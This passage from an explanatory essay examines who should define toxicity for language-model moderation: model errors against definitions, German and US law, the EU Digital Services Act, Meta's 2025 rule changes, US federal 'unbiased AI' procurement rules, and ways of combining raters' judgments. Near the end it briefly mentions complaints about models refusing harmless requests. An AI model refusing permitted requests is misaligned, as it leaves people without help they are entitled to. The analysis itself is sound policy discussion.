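A model that fails to apply a definition may be following a habit from training. The best evidence is the gap for women in Wang and Song's study. Casanova and colleagues found a broader sign when they asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and measured how closely the explanation matched the dataset's definition. Models with closer explanations labelled the data more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. Casanova and colleagues also found that giving models definitions and examples corrected only 34.8% of the errors they made without them, and 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence.

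The rule may instead be too vague to settle the case. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, when one model called a post rude and another called it safe, the first tended to cite the policy's definition of rudeness and the second its exceptions. Careful human moderators could disagree in the same way without disobeying the policy.

Alternatively, the model may have applied the definition correctly and the label may follow a different one. Hy4's verdicts on immigrants are a clear case. Results from Casanova and colleagues also hint at this. A definition of hate speech from a set of news comments produced slightly higher average accuracy (82.6%) than the datasets' own definitions (82.0%), so the raters who labelled those datasets may not have followed the published wording. A confident "error" that no prompt can correct could therefore come from the model's training or from a wrong label.

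Existing datasets can't separate these explanations, because each text usually has labels based on only one definition. Paschalides and colleagues suggest labelling the same texts under several definitions, with a separate label for each criterion. Researchers would first record the model's decisions without giving it a definition. Several people would then apply each definition to each text without seeing those decisions, and the model would do the same.

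Suppose that under a permissive rule the model still removes 40 posts that the original labels mark as allowed. If the people applying the rule would also remove 15 of them, those labels were wrong. If they split over another 10, the rule is vague, and clearer wording should increase agreement among the people and between them and the model. The last 15 are the model's mistakes, but they are evidence that it is following habit instead of the rule only if it makes fewer mistakes on posts where the rule requires the decision it would have made anyway. If it errs equally often on both kinds of post, it is bad at applying the rule in general. The override success rate can't distinguish these two problems, because it leaves out the posts where the rule matches the model's usual decision or, as in the hate speech test, combines them with the posts where it doesn't.

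To find out where a habit comes from, researchers would have to repeat the test on a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and on the version its developer later trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. Casanova et al. and Barreto et al. both propose this comparison. If the failures appear only in the later version, the later training is the likely cause. A base model may need a few worked examples before it can apply a rule, so both versions should get the same examples. Companies rarely release base versions of their largest models, so outside researchers could measure inertia in those models but could not trace it to a stage of training.

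## Who should set the definition, and how can several be combined?

Even a model that followed every written rule would need someone to write the rules. Legislators, platform executives and government purchasing officials have all tried to do this in recent years. Some changed what counts as hateful, while others kept the definition and changed who applies it or who has to explain it.

### National and European law

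In Germany, a public post saying "People of that religion are vermin" could lead to prosecution. Section 130 of the German Criminal Code prohibits inciting hatred or calling for violence against part of the population, and attacking people's dignity by maliciously maligning that group, if this could disturb the public peace. *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code*, by the German anti-discrimination organisation BUG, explains that subsection 1 originally mentioned only "segments of the population". Germany had to change the wording after a European Union framework decision required member states to protect individual members of a group as well.

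In the United States the same post is almost always legal. Since the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in Brandenburg v. Ohio, a state can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Threats against particular people are a separate exception, but there is no general exception for hate speech. Private companies may still remove the post, so the definition most Americans encounter is one written by a platform.

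Defenders of the German approach argue that people can't take part in public life as equals if others may publicly call them vermin. Critics answer that words like "maliciously" give prosecutors a lot of discretion, and that people will keep lawful opinions to themselves for fear of prosecution. Defenders of the American approach add that any power to ban hateful opinions passes to the next government, which may define "hateful" differently. Their critics reply that the targets of hatred bear the harm of protecting such speech. The two sides disagree partly about values and partly about whether a hostile crowd or a hostile government is more dangerous.

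A company can't avoid the conflict by following only the laws of the places where it has offices. Parts of section 130 of the *German Criminal Code* can apply to material posted from abroad if people in Germany can see it and certain other conditions hold, according to an official translation on Gesetze im Internet.

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 counts content as illegal if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state, and adds no definition of hate speech of its own. A post can therefore be illegal in one member state and legal in another. The act mainly changes procedure. Platforms must let people report illegal content, tell authors which law or house rule a removed post broke, and offer a way to appeal. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to public debate and fundamental rights.

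Supporters like the act because companies still write their own rules but have to publish them and justify each removal. Critics worry that vaguely defined risks and fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover will lead companies to remove lawful speech when in doubt. Hartmann and colleagues point out that such duties assume someone can measure harmful content. The act therefore gives companies a reason to use classifiers but lets them choose which definition of toxicity the classifiers apply.

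### Meta's hateful conduct rules

On 7 January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, rewrote its hate speech rules and renamed them "hateful conduct" rules. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, found that Meta had deleted a statement that hate speech creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion, along with every mention of the offline violence it might cause. Meta had also added permissions, including one that lets users allege that people are mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. Meta still prohibits other slurs, blackface and Holocaust denial, according to Fortune (2025).

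Written as a logical condition, this part of the change is

new(x) = old(x) AND NOT (x alleges mental illness or abnormality on the basis of gender or sexual orientation).

Meta's exception covers the statement "Gay people are mentally ill" but not the same allegation about members of a religion. Changing the threshold on a toxicity score could not have created this distinction. Meta controlled the definition before and after the change, and nobody outside the company had to approve the change.

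Meta gave two main reasons for the change. It said users should be able to say on Facebook what people can say about immigration and gender on television or in Congress, and it believes 10–20% of its millions of daily removals are mistakes. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, quotes both reasons in an analysis that calls the change promising.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supports reducing moderation mistakes but condemns the new permissions. It asks why Meta applied its standard so selectively, particularly in allowing more speech against LGBTQ+ people. Kayyali (2025) argues in *Meta's Content Moderation Changes Are Going to Have a Real World Impact* that the new wording specifically allows more hateful content about transgender people, immigrants and women.

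Mistaken removals are a reason to enforce a rule more carefully, but they don't show that the rule is wrong, because the rule already allowed those posts. The comparison with Congress is about the definition itself. Taken literally, though, it would also permit Holocaust denial, which is legal in the United States. Meta's defenders can reply that gender and immigration are subjects of current political debate and the Holocaust is not. That may be a good reason to treat them differently, but Meta would then have to decide which questions are open to debate.

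### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government has intervened as a customer. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", a model must be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can easily find out about them.

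The order is about political bias and doesn't define toxicity, but the two subjects overlap. The only dogma it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), in which it includes concepts such as unconscious bias, systemic racism and "transgenderism". One of its examples of bias is a model that told a user not to misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. An agency might therefore call a developer's judgment ideological if the developer marks misgendering as toxic in preference training. It might also do so if the developer marks misgendering as harmless, although the order gives no example of a dogma on that side.

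Vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. This favours written definitions of toxicity, because a company can disclose the full text of a rule in a system prompt but can only describe what a model learned from thousands of preference pairs.

Officials then changed the wording several times. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave all agencies instructions for applying the order. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describe the clause's stages, and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition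 policy for new contracts* quotes the final version. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* covers separate guidance from the Department of Defense.

| Document | Date | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | July 2025 | No favouring of dogmas "such as DEI" |
| Budget office memo | December 2025 | No favouring of dogmas, with no example named |
| GSA, first draft | March 2026 | DEI named as a dogma |
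| GSA, revised draft | June 2026 | No favouring of dogmas, with no example named |
| GSA, final clause | September 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Defense guidance | Autumn 2026 | Both principles, and 15 business days to answer a notice of a violation |

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes the order as protecting Americans from answers in which ideology has displaced accuracy. The order gives the example of an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. It says the government should hesitate to regulate private AI models but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice truth to ideology.

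The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities deeply concerning. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and three other groups objected to GSA's June draft. They argued that nobody had defined neutrality or objectivity well enough to measure them, so an administration could use the requirement to put political pressure on developers. Hickok (2026) instead objects that the budget office's memo is too lenient, because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides for only weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

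GSA's final clause meets some of these objections, but the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, EFF's legal director says that she doesn't know exactly what this phrase means and that people could understand it very differently.

Even an apparently neutral test can favour one definition. The budget office suggests asking vendors for results from tests that use pairs of politically oriented prompts. Such a test might compare how a model responds to an insult aimed at white people and the same insult aimed at Black people. If equal treatment counts as unbiased, the test assumes that attacks on a socially dominant group count as much as attacks on other groups, which Khurana and colleagues leave to the author of a definition to decide. Some people think they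 should count equally, and others think that insults do more harm to groups with less power.

These purchasing rules could also conflict with European rules. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the GSA clause requires contractors to disclose whether they have modified a model to comply with a foreign government's requirements. The disclosure requirement does not ban such modifications, but a company that adjusted its model to follow German law would have to tell a customer that might regard the adjustment as ideological.

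### When majorities contradict each other

If no single authority is acceptable to everyone, many people could decide together, but this can lead to a logical problem even when they all accept the same rule.

Suppose a text counts as toxic only if it targets a group and incites hostility. Three raters apply this rule to an angry post about families who moved to a town from a neighbouring country.

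| | Targets a group? | Incites hostility? | Toxic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each rater has applied the rule correctly to their own reading of the post. A majority thinks the post targets a group, and a majority thinks it incites hostility. The post should therefore be toxic under the rule, but a majority says it is not.

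Hiring more raters can make this contradiction more common. If each rater has a 60% chance of answering yes to each question, independently, the majority votes of three raters will contradict each other on about 12% of texts. In a very large crowd, about 60% would say yes to each question but only 36% would say yes to both, so the contradiction would be almost certain. It is less common when answers are correlated, as they probably are in practice, since a reader who sees an attack on a group is more likely to see hostility too.

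The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that replacing majority voting with some other procedure doesn't solve the problem in general. They considered procedures that meet three conditions:

- The procedure works for any set of answers, provided each person's answers are consistent.
- Every person counts equally.
- The group's answer to each question depends only on people's answers to that question, and the same standard applies to every question.

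No such procedure can always give the group complete and consistent answers if it must decide whether each of two conditions is true and whether both are true.

The example with three raters shows why. The statements "the post targets a group", "the post incites hostility" and "the post is not toxic" each have two supporters. If every rater counts equally and the same standard applies to every statement, the procedure must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them all contradicts the rule, and so does rejecting them all, because the post would then be toxic without targeting a group or inciting hostility. Similar examples exist for any larger odd number of raters. With an even number, a tie is enough, because "yes" and "no" have equal support and the procedure can't treat them differently.

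Anyone who combines judgments therefore has to give something up. One option is to vote on each criterion and derive the verdict from the results. The post is then toxic, and the moderator can give its author two reasons, each supported by a majority. But two of the three raters think the verdict is wrong, and rater 2 could prevent it by falsely answering "no" to the first question. The result also depends on how the person who writes the rule divides the rule into questions. If raters answered the single question "Does the post incite hostility against a group?", only rater 1 would say yes, and the post would stay up.

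Voting on the verdict follows most raters' conclusions, but those raters may not share a reason for them. This is especially likely when a rule joins its conditions with "or", as Perspective's annotation scheme did. Suppose one rater thinks a comment is rude but won't drive people away, a second thinks it will drive people away but isn't rude, and a third thinks neither. Two of the three call it toxic, but only one finds it rude and only one thinks it will drive people away. If a platform had to tell the author which part of its rule the comment broke, the platform could not give a reason that most of its raters accept.

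Another option is to require more than a simple majority. With two criteria, the group's answers can't contradict each other if it accepts a statement only when more than two thirds of raters do. If more than two thirds accepted each of the three statements above, fewer than a third would reject each one, so at least one person would accept all three, which no consistent person can do. However, many questions stay undecided under this rule. In the example, exactly two thirds of raters accept each statement, so the group would reach no conclusion and someone else would have to decide.

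Voting on criteria seems better when people are applying a rule on someone's behalf, because others can then check and contest their reasons. Voting on verdicts is better for measuring how many people consider a text toxic. In either case, a dataset should record each rater's answer to every question, since nobody can recover the answers on the criteria from the verdicts alone.

### Who could decide

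Elected governments have the clearest claim to make rules that bind everyone, because they can compel companies to comply, voters can remove them, and courts can overrule them. But a government can use a law against hatred or extremism to silence the people it should protect. In 2023, for example, Russia's Supreme Court declared what it called the international LGBT movement extremist. A model used in many countries is also subject to many different governments.

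Developers have practical control because they can change a model's weights and test the effects. A single developer can also keep a rule consistent across many products. But nobody elected developers, and they have commercial reasons to please governments and large customers. A few companies can also end up setting the limits of speech for people in countries they know little about, as illustrated by the translated platform policies that Korre and colleagues collected.

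An operator, such as a gaming forum or a hospital, knows its setting and can write a rule that suits it. People who dislike the rule can go elsewhere, at least if the service is small and has competitors. This is a weaker defence of the operator's choice when most of a person's friends use the platform. Being able to leave also does little to protect outsiders, because the members of a racist forum may be happy with its rules. Hartmann and colleagues note that when a model takes a policy in the prompt, whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

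The case for letting individual users decide what counts as toxic is strongest for what they read. Someone who enjoys crude jokes can see them without imposing them on anyone else. The case is much weaker for messages a chatbot writes for them to send to others. A user who wants help insulting a neighbour shouldn't get to decide alone whether the insult is acceptable. Individual choice has limits even for reading, because hiding threats from their target doesn't stop other people from reading and acting on them.

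Targeted groups bear most of the harm and often recognise coded insults that outsiders miss. Letting them set the definition would also correct for majority votes, which tend to leave out their views. But members of a group disagree, as participants in the study of reclaimed slurs did, and someone has to decide who speaks for them. Different groups can also make conflicting claims. A religious organisation may see a joke about its beliefs as an attack, while gay former members see it as a reply to years of abuse.

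In a public assembly, randomly chosen people hear evidence and discuss it before they vote. They don't have to win an election or sell a product, and they can listen to the people a rule would affect. Random selection still leaves small groups with few seats or none. An assembly of 100 people has a 37% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Organisers can reserve seats, but they then have to choose which groups get them, just as an operator does when selecting a jury of raters.

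### Asking the public to write a model's principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran Collective Constitutional AI, the best-known attempt to let the public write rules for a language model. It builds on constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution, and these judgments partly replace human preferences.

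About 1,000 American adults used an online platform called Polis to vote on principles for a chatbot and propose their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis groups participants by how they vote, and it found two groups in this case. The researchers scored statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated shares of each group that agree with a statement. A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. One that 95% of one group and 40% of the other support scores 0.38, even if the first group is much larger.

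The researchers merged similar statements, rewrote those with high consensus as principles, and trained a model on them. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The new model did about as well on language and mathematics tasks as a model trained on Anthropic's constitution, and it showed less bias than that model in a test covering nine social categories.

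This shows that developers can train a working model on principles they did not choose. It is less useful for settling disputes about toxicity, because the measure of consensus filters out the statements on which the groups disagree. When a user raises one of these subjects, the model's response depends on the rest of its training, which the developer controls. Both groups might also support a principle against hateful answers but disagree about which answers are hateful.

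The multiplication protects only groups that Polis detects. A small minority that votes like its neighbours on most statements, but differs on the few that concern it, would not form its own group, so its objections would hardly change the score.

### Keeping the disagreement on record

Hartmann and colleagues argue that a definition can be legitimate without consensus. They want researchers to define toxicity together with the communities it affects, through an open and documented process. Where people systematically disagree, they want datasets to record how the disagreement depends on the raters' identities and on the group that a text targets. Systems built on the data should pass this information on instead of averaging it away, and the toxicity score should reflect how much people agree. They also recommend replacing the single toxicity score with several tools under shared governance,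 each measuring a specific concept.

Researchers can follow this advice fairly easily because they can publish several results, for example, that toxicity on a forum rose by one community's definition and fell by another's. But a moderator must still keep a post or remove it, and a chatbot must give a single answer. Recording the disagreement shows whose view was overruled, but it doesn't determine whose view should be followed.

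It also leaves open who counts as an affected community. After Meta's change, gay and transgender users could clearly claim a place in the discussion, and so could religious conservatives whose posts the old rule removed. Including both seems right, but the organiser still has to decide whether to give them equal weight or to give more weight to the people the posts describe.

### A fixed minimum with local rules above it

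A common compromise is to prohibit a small set of texts everywhere and let each community prohibit more. A support group might also prohibit all insults, while a comedy forum might add nothing.

EU criminal law already works in a similar way. The 2008 framework decision that changed Germany's wording requires every member state to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Countries can protect further groups, and many do, so national laws share a common minimum but are not identical.

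It has also led to a dispute about the minimum, because the list does not include sexual orientation, gender or disability. In 2021 the European Commission proposed a step that would let the EU set broader common rules on hate speech. Every national government had to agree to the proposal, and in January 2024 the European Parliament was still urging them to do so.

The size of the minimum depends heavily on how people choose it. If it contains only what every community already prohibits, no community has to ban anything it now permits, but the minimum may be very small. For example, if each of 20 communities independently has a 5% chance of permitting a certain kind of text, the chance that all 20 prohibit it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the minimum contains whatever most communities prohibit, it will be larger, but the minority has to accept the majority's definition. A majority could support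 a general ban on slurs, for instance, which would prevent a community from using a word it has reclaimed.

German and American law are a small test of the first approach. Both countries punish serious threats against particular people and direct incitement to imminent violence, so a minimum based on both would include these. It would leave out "People of that religion are vermin", which Germany may punish and the United States protects. The overlap is useful because it covers some of the most dangerous speech in two countries with very different traditions. It leaves most controversial cases to local rules.

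Requiring near-unanimity to prohibit a text favours permission. Requiring the same level of agreement to permit a text would favour restriction. People who expect to be targets will tend to want the restrictive rule, and people who expect to be censored will tend to want the permissive one. Communities can therefore disagree about the voting rule for the same reasons they disagree about toxicity.

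Local rules may also need an upper limit on what they can prohibit. Without one, a community could ban all criticism of its leaders as hateful. The limit would be a second list, of speech that no local rule may prohibit, and someone would have to write that list too. Some of the complaints behind the American order concern this upper limit, since they are about models that refuse harmless requests.

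Developers now set much of the minimum for chatbots, because they decide which parts of a model's behaviour an operator's instructions can change. They could share that power by publishing each item in the minimum, consulting people in the countries where they offer the model, and requiring broad agreement across opposing groups before adding or removing an item. Opposing groups would probably agree more easily about death threats than about the remark about vermin. But if the remark stays out of the minimum, members of the religion who live in a community that tolerates the remark cannot appeal to anyone outside that community, so they have good reason to keep asking for it to be included.
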